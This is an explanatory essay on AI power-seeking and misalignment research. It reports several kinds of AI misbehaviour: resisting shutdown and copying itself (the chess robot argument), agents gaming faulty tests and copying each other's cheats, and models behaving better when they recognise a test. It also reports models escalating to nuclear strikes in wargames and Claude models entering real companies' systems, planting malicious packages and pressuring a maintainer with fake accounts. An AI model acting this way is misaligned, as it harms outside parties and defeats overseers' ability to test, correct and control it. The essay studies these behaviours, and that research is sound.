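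Selecting for docile behaviour will therefore produce real docility only if the behaviour is hard to fake. Dogs would have found it hard to fake because they lived with people all their lives and could not tell when a breeder was judging them. An AI system that recognised its tests could fake it much more easily. Developers can make faking harder by using realistic tests, monitoring systems after release and examining their inner workings. Hendrycks warns that even reliably reading an AI's beliefs might not be enough, because an agent could sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. People deceive themselves in a similar way. In one survey, 94 per cent of academics said they were in the top half of their field.

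### Power as a means to other ends

An AI system might seek power simply because power is useful. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that even AI systems with harmless goals could cause harm unless people design them carefully. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Suppose the robot plays ten games a day, and its owner has a 5 per cent chance of switching it off for good at the end of each day. On average it will play 200 more games. If it gave up a day's chess to disable the switch, and its parts then lasted ten years, it would play more than 36,000. A robot that chose its actions only to maximize the number of games it played would disable the switch.

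It would have similar reasons to take over other computers, to play more games at once, and to hide copies of itself in case its owner destroyed the original. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it prefer draughts, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro says it would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though it would need no anger or ambition. An ordinary chess program does none of this because, as Boudry and Friederich note, it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world.

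Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve almost any final goal. The aims he lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, for example, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

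An AI with modest goals could still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep recounting them, as long as this had no downside and it had nothing better to do. He accepts that agents may find resources not worth the effort of pursuing, especially if they lack advanced technology or face equally powerful rivals.

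When LeCun posted his article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged it in a discussion that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. His reply, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, describes an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell points out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the agent has no hatred and no survival instinct.

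Suppose the person would otherwise interfere with probability p. If pressing the button carries no risk, it raises the chance of success from 1 − p to 1, which is an improvement for any p above zero. If pressing it had a probability c of ruining the errand, the agent would press it only if p were greater than c. An agent with a harmless goal may therefore leave people alone because interfering with them is not worth the risk.

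### How much of the thesis survives?

The philosopher Gallow argues more generally, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to amass resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

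Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. If intelligence tells us nothing about an AI's goals, we can imagine drawing them at random. Each possible world W gets a number D(W), which measures how much the AI wants that world. The numbers are independent of one another, and we have no reason to expect any world to score higher than another. The AI then chooses the act A with the highest expected value,

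Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the AI does A, and Σ means adding up the results for all the worlds. Gallow proves that, in any single decision, such an AI is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way round. If its only options were to let its owner switch it off or to stop him, it would be equally likely to choose either.

An AI with random goals does have some biases. It slightly favours acts with more certain outcomes, and in a series of decisions it tends to keep its options open. For example, if it can take one prize today or wait and choose from 99 others, it will take today's only if that is its favourite of the 100. If the strength of its desire for each prize is drawn at random from the same bell curve, the chance of this is 1 in 100.

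A tendency to keep its present goals arises in much the same way. Suppose the AI can keep its goals and then choose between two prizes, or accept new goals that would make it take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: either prize with its present goals, or the first prize with new ones. Keeping its goals lets it choose the better of two outcomes instead of getting only one. If its desires for the three outcomes again come from the same bell curve, it will keep its goals two times out of three.

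Gallow denies that these biases make catastrophe likely. An AI biased towards having more choices may still risk its own survival. Suppose it can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its goals are random, it will more often choose roulette, because that can lead to further choices. A bias can also make one act more likely than another without making either likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false" but contains "grains of truth".

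Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power but do not destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners.

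Gallow's result depends heavily on the AI's goals being random. A random goal can concern every detail of the world, including the AI's own actions, so the AI is as likely to dislike stopping its owner as to like it. People rarely give AI systems goals like that. A firm that tells an agent to increase profits specifies the result but leaves the method largely open, and money, information and continued operation are all useful for increasing profits. Gallow accepts that training could make an AI's goals less random, and calls for research into what goals future systems will have.

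The thesis is much more plausible if we restrict it to certain agents. An AI system has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown if it plans far ahead, cares much more about results than about methods, and can do both with little downside or risk. The milk-delivery system doesn't plan far ahead, but an agent with an open-ended business goal could meet all three conditions. A more capable agent would meet the last one more easily because it is less likely to fail. Gallow warns against assuming that the downsides shrink as intelligence rises, since we don't know what an alien mind would count as a downside. But if an agent cares only about results, a risk of failure is a downside to it whatever those results are.

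### What the danger would look like

An AI system with something like a primate's drive to dominate would want to outrank others as an end in itself. It would compete with other AI systems as well as with people, and might keep competing after it had all the resources it could use. It might also want to keep people alive so that it could rule them. Zador, LeCun and Pinker give good reasons to doubt that AI would have such a drive, unless it learned it from us.

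Selection would change the whole population of AI systems, possibly before any single system did anything alarming. Systems that were good at attracting users, passing inspections or making themselves hard to replace would become more common. We could infer little about these later systems from the good behaviour of today's. People would have to track which systems were spreading and why in order to notice the danger, and they would need to keep control over copying to stop it.

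Instrumental reasoning could make the first sufficiently capable system dangerous, even if it had no rivals and had never evolved. It would harm people because they were in its way or had something it could use. It might cooperate for years while that served its goal, but Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change instantly once harming people served the goal better. Redesigning its goals would address the cause, and so would ensuring that it could achieve them better by leaving people alone than by interfering with them.

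If an AI seized power, people therefore could not tell from that alone whether it wanted to rule or wanted power for some other goal. They could learn more from whether it would ever give the power up. Omohundro's chess robot would surrender everything it had taken if that led to more chess, but a system that wanted to rule would refuse.

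## Do AI models trained on human writing take over human vices?

An AI system could learn to imitate people who want to dominate others, because human writing is full of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that language models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the text they are trained on. If he is right, the inheritance claim could be true of AI even though AI did not evolve by natural selection.

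### How a model learns to play a character

Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages. During pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next words in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and online discussions. During post-training, they adjust the same network using conversations between a user and an AI assistant, reinforcing helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones.

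Predicting what people will say or do requires some grasp of their motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this with a story completed by a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had only been pretrained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a story, a network needs some model of how ambition competes with friendship. Pretraining teaches it to produce many characters, or personas, with their own traits and motives, and some of them are cruel.

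Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If developers reinforce patient answers about cooking, the network will probably portray the Assistant as patient on other subjects too.

The simplest version of this idea treats training like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would put a security flaw in 90 per cent of programs, and that an honest one would do so by mistake in 5 per cent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds by 18, so after n of them the odds of malice are

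(1/99) × 18ⁿ.

The probability of malice rises from 1 per cent to 15 per cent after one flawed program, and to 98 per cent after three. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a class on computer security, an honest programmer would be as likely to write it as a malicious programmer, and the probability would stay at 1 per cent. Real training takes far more examples, and Marks and colleagues consider the Bayesian version somewhat too strong.

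Their evidence includes two cases in which Claude models wrote as if they were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, in charge of a vending machine, promised to deliver to a customer in person and said it would be wearing a blazer and a red tie. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, a remark about hiding its secret goal, and Claude continued by naming paperclips. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded a desire for paperclips. Claude seems to have borrowed the goal from writing about dangerous AI, where paperclips are a stock example, though naming a goal is very different from pursuing it.

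### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could change its behaviour well beyond that task. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. The model did not change in this way when Betley and colleagues trained it on secure code instead.

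According to the persona account, the training examples make a malicious Assistant more probable because people who secretly put security flaws in other people's software are more likely than most to be malicious. The account also predicts that the reason for writing the code should matter, and Marks and colleagues report that the wider misalignment disappears if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code.

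The effect is less common than the most famous results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

### Villains inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect, then showed that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance could also produce it. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

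The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen sharply in the misaligned models and strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed. The most influential feature was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

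In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers. The reward was only a number, with no description of a villain. Yet the models became misaligned on unrelated questions too, and their written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the network had already learned such a character.

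Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace features of this kind back to human writing. They used four smaller models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent at most after training on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features, and found descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and coercion, and a good deal of mockery and cynical opinion. This is only a correlation. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which pages the models saw in pretraining, and the search doesn't prove that these pages created the features.

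Training the models further on the pages themselves did not reliably make them misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. The researchers also had another AI model write conversations between a user and an assistant based on the same pages. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4 per cent with far less incoherence, while training on conversations based on random pages raised it to only 4 per cent. Both the villainous content and its presentation as something an AI assistant would say therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such training may attach an existing persona to the Assistant instead of teaching the network a new one.

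These experiments are good evidence that models acquire destructive characters in pretraining. Many of those characters are fictional, though. Wang and colleagues describe the toxic persona's style as comically evil, and several of the other influential features concern sarcasm. A model trained on human writing picks up our ideas about wicked people as well as evidence of how people behave, and the two can differ greatly. The worst atrocities in history depended more on planning and obedience than on open malice. A model that had picked up those habits would not talk like a villain, so it could pass many of these tests.

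### Do other models behave the same way?

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training topic. If a model misbehaved at rate r₀ before training and r₁ afterwards, they calculated the shift as

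(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, is a shift of 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

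The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed the least. Gemma 4 still became considerably more deceptive. A shift of 0.43 would raise a starting rate of 60 per cent to 77 per cent. Qwen3.8 may have seemed immune only because the training technique could not adjust the parts that combine information from different words in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral changed the most, but it also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset and did not test the strongest commercial models of 2026.

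Schreiber and Goldstein also found large differences between models. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and misalignment, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. Training data seems to matter at least as much as size. All four models in the study by Vetter and colleagues had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and all became misaligned after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

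Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any wider change. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. A network can evidently learn a bad habit without immediately taking on a bad character, which is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian version.

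The change may begin inside the network before it affects the answers. Wang and colleagues found that training on data with only 5 per cent bad examples made the toxic persona feature more active, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both results fit the view that narrow training brings out something already in the model.

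### From cheating to sabotage

This problem can arise even if developers never train a model on deliberately harmful answers. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task. A model may learn to get a high score by tampering with the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that learning to cheat in this way could lead to much wider misconduct. According to Amodei, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. These were real training tasks from the company's production work, so the result was less artificial than the experiments with insecure code. Once Claude had learned to cheat, it also began to behave destructively in other ways, which Amodei interprets as Claude having decided that it must be a "bad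 person".

Researchers remedied this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because cheating would help them understand the training tasks better. Cheating then no longer implied bad character, and the wider misconduct did not follow. This strongly supports the persona account, since the cheating was the same in both cases and only its apparent meaning differed.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple setting that other researchers can use. Reward hacking again increased misalignment, and permission to cheat again reduced it. Closing the loopholes also reduced it. But training the model beforehand on documents meant to give it a harmless view of cheating did not protect it, even though its answers suggested it had accepted that view. Changing a model's stated values may therefore not change how later training affects it.

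Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight.

The inheritance claim explains only part of this. A model can discover a loophole through reward alone, without human examples. But it may learn from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that association could turn a small flaw in training into a much larger one. Amodei suspects that training contains many such traps that developers may not notice until it is too late.

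### Do stories about AI make AI worse?

Pretraining data includes stories about machines such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Amodei worries that stories in which AI rebels against humanity could teach models to predict that they will rebel too.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, which cut about 9 per cent of the documents. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial articles and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for the third version and well in those added for the fourth.

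The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of imaginary situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. There were two sets of questions. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the first set but not the second, so the second set is the fairer test.

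| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time. The 45 and 51 per cent scores are so close to this that they may reflect confusion or indifference more than a tendency towards bad choices. The 9 and 6 per cent scores can't be the result of guessing. So the experiment is better evidence that models learn good behaviour from descriptions of AI than that they learn bad behaviour.

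The good effect also lasted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may have made it easier for post-training to correct. But bad examples had a lasting effect on some versions that received them only near the end of pretraining.

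Tice and colleagues removed only descriptions of AI from the training data and left in human greed, betrayal and ambition. The filtered model still made the bad choice in 22 to 31 per cent of cases. It may have learned some of those choices from human characters, or it may have been too weak to understand the questions. Filtering out a human vice would test more directly whether models inherit vices from human writing. Nobody has yet removed human betrayal from pretraining data, and a model trained without it might be unable to recognise betrayal at all.

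These were also small models answering multiple-choice questions, not capable agents with something to gain. And the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on harmful material.

### Kindness in the same text

If a model can pick up the traits of a tyrant from pretraining, it can also pick up those of a conscientious nurse. Human writing includes laws, apologies, arguments about fairness, and many stories in which readers are meant to side with the victim. Charles Rubin feared that a mind without human biology might lack our reasons for restraint, but a language model could at least learn from this writing how a restrained person behaves and why.

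Research on the inside of networks supports this. Marks and colleagues describe other researchers' finding that models represent the Assistant much as they represent helpful, professional human characters. The pattern of activity that distinguishes such characters from others already exists before post-training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training strengthens the villainous features and weakens some others, and that restoring some of the weakened features makes the model behave well again.

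Good behaviour can also return quickly. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all the misalignment, and accurate health advice worked nearly as well. But recovery may be less stable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers found that an apparently instant recovery was largely a side effect of differences in the length of the training answers. Once they made the lengths comparable, they could switch models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

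So a model inherits a large cast of characters, not simply human nature, and developers choose among these characters with imperfect tools. Anthropic tries to guide the choice with a "constitution", a document describing the values and personality it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues add that developers should think about what each answer they reinforce implies about the Assistant. Training a model to say it doesn't know its confidential instructions may encourage lying in general, whereas training it to say it can't reveal them would not.

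Good traits can also be dangerous if a model takes them to extremes. Amodei imagines an AI that takes moral arguments about animals so seriously that it decides to exterminate humanity because people eat them. He compares a badly trained model to the small proportion of people who do severe harm despite a decent upbringing, except that the model might be far more powerful. He also doesn't think good AI systems would necessarily keep bad ones in check. People vary widely, but AI companies use similar training methods, so many systems could fail in the same way at once.

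Even so, Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He says the usual argument for power-seeking assumes a machine devoted to one narrow goal, whereas real models have inherited a complicated mixture of motivations. A model could still come to want power as part of its personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals. Such a model would resemble the dominant primate that Zador and LeCun thought AI had no reason to become.

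### Is a persona a role or a motive?

An actor can play Macbeth without wanting to murder anyone, and a model that talks like a tyrant might similarly just be producing a plausible speech. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what lies behind the Assistant, the role the model plays. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Giving the Assistant a good character would be enough to make the system safe on the first view, but not on the second.

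In one experiment, researchers gave Claude an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Although Claude was completing the user's words, it gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. The version that had only been pretrained usually treated the two outcomes of such flips as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences therefore influenced text in which the Assistant was not speaking. The researchers are unsure whether the network has acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits have merely leaked into the other characters it produces, and their experiments do not settle it.

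A system could deceive people even if none of its personas lied. Suppose a network can portray two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might portray Alice as a liar. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be sincere, so someone who examined only the characters would miss the deception.

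The harm an AI system does is the same whether it has a vice or is only playing a character who does. If a model connected to a bank empties a customer's account while playing a thief, the customer loses as much as if the model had wanted the money. The argument from human nature is about lasting destructive dispositions, and a role can amount to one. A model that plays a saboteur whenever it gets a certain kind of instruction has a lasting disposition to sabotage, even if the character disappears when the conversation ends.

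The distinction matters much more for predicting and preventing harm, because a settled motive would tend to appear in many situations, while a role depends on cues that testers may never think to try. A model's behaviour can also change suddenly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a brief period when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. A test can also be a cue. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and that a model became more misaligned when researchers altered its internal activity to make it treat a test as real. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be part of a role that the model plays only in tests.

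Personas may also explain less about the behavior of future systems. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing only against themselves became very good at winning without seeing a human example. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer reinforcement learning could give language models goals that don't come from any persona, although they noticed no such change in 2025, when companies greatly expanded this kind of training. If models do develop such goals, human vices and human decency will both influence them less, and the instrumental reasons for seeking power that Omohundro and Bostrom described will matter more.

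## What have AI systems done when they could cause harm?

Researchers have also watched what models do when causing harm would help them win a game or finish a task. In 2026 several models went further and attacked real people and organisations during tests. At least four explanations are possible. A model might have learned malice from human writing and want to hurt people. It might be reckless, and pursue its task without regard for who gets hurt. It might believe that nothing around it is real. Or the behaviour might be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the unusual conditions of the test. Each explanation predicts something different:

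| Explanation | If the victim is clearly real | If harm would not help the task | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human malice | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm continues |
| Recklessness | Harm continues | Harm stops | Harm occurs when a task is hard to finish without it |
| Belief that nothing is real | Harm stops | No clear prediction | Harm occurs only if the model mistakes reality for a test |
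| Artefact of the test | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Harm stops |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A reckless model might, for instance, talk itself into believing that its victim is imaginary.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced its intention publicly but chose its action privately, so it could bluff. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

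The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. Eight of the options were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

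GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a final turn known in advance, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have underestimated its willingness to use nuclear weapons.

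Earlier language models also tended to escalate in simpler conflict games, according to Payne, who cites a 2024 study of several models by Rivera and colleagues. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. Payne's own games had no human players to compare the models with. Real leaders' record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945 isn't a fair comparison, because a leader who starts a nuclear war may die in it.

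Little in these games suggests malice. The models usually discussed nuclear weapons as a way to win. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets, although Gemini once threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. If the second explanation is right, the models inherited strategists' ideas, which is different from inheriting an urge to kill.

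The set-up probably explains a good deal too. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to threaten a full nuclear strike. A player about to lose a game also has nothing to fear from a nuclear war in it. Payne varied the crisis and the deadline, but not whether the models had reason to think the war was real, so we can't tell from the results how much of the behavior was recklessness and how much came from knowing it was a game.

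### Cooperation for points

Economists use games to test a milder kind of selfishness. In a typical game, four players have 100 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 200 points. But players get back only half a point for every point they contribute, so anyone who cares only about their own score should contribute nothing.

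Li and Shirado report in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) that models that reason before answering gave less than models that don't, perhaps because they work out that giving less earns them more points. This resembles the finding that more intelligent people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Giving less is weak evidence of malice, because a player may do it only to keep more points, whereas a malicious player would give up points to make the others worse off.

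Other evidence suggests that reasoning need not make a model selfish. Payne describes a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. The models' written explanations included reasoning about how long a game would last and what the opponent was likely to do. OpenAI's models nevertheless stayed highly cooperative, even when hostile opponents exploited them. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. Cooperation therefore seems to depend on differences between companies' models as well as on reasoning.

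### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

People break rules more readily when they see others do so and get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. Most agents used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were told not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw that the automatic checker had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that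 saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

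Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

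Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record did not show whether the checker had accepted the cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed that the checker had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in another setting, where an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

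Nobody was hurt in these experiments, and agents can copy a working program without malice. They may have taken the checker's approval as permission. Among agents with an empty record, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when they were given one sentence explaining that the checker accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Or the agents may simply have learned a method from the record, which would explain why so many copied cheats that it marked as rejected.

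Conformity is still dangerous in AI, whether models learned it from human writing or from training to please human judges. A large team of AI agents could do serious harm even if each would have behaved well alone.

### Attacks on real organisations

Games and exercises do not show how a model would treat a real victim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company later found a fourth case. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

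In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the incidents. The models had reasoned in quite different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped.
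- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

The company at first accepted what Mythos 5 wrote and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment largely withdrew that explanation. Researchers changed the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

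When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased, because it chose interpretations that let it continue.

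The company did not find that Claude had any goal beyond finishing its task. The models did not coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done, and some tried to stop. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as serious.

### Telling the model that its victim is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July while testing Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting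 it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. During a long task, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated copy of the incident, where it could not harm anyone.

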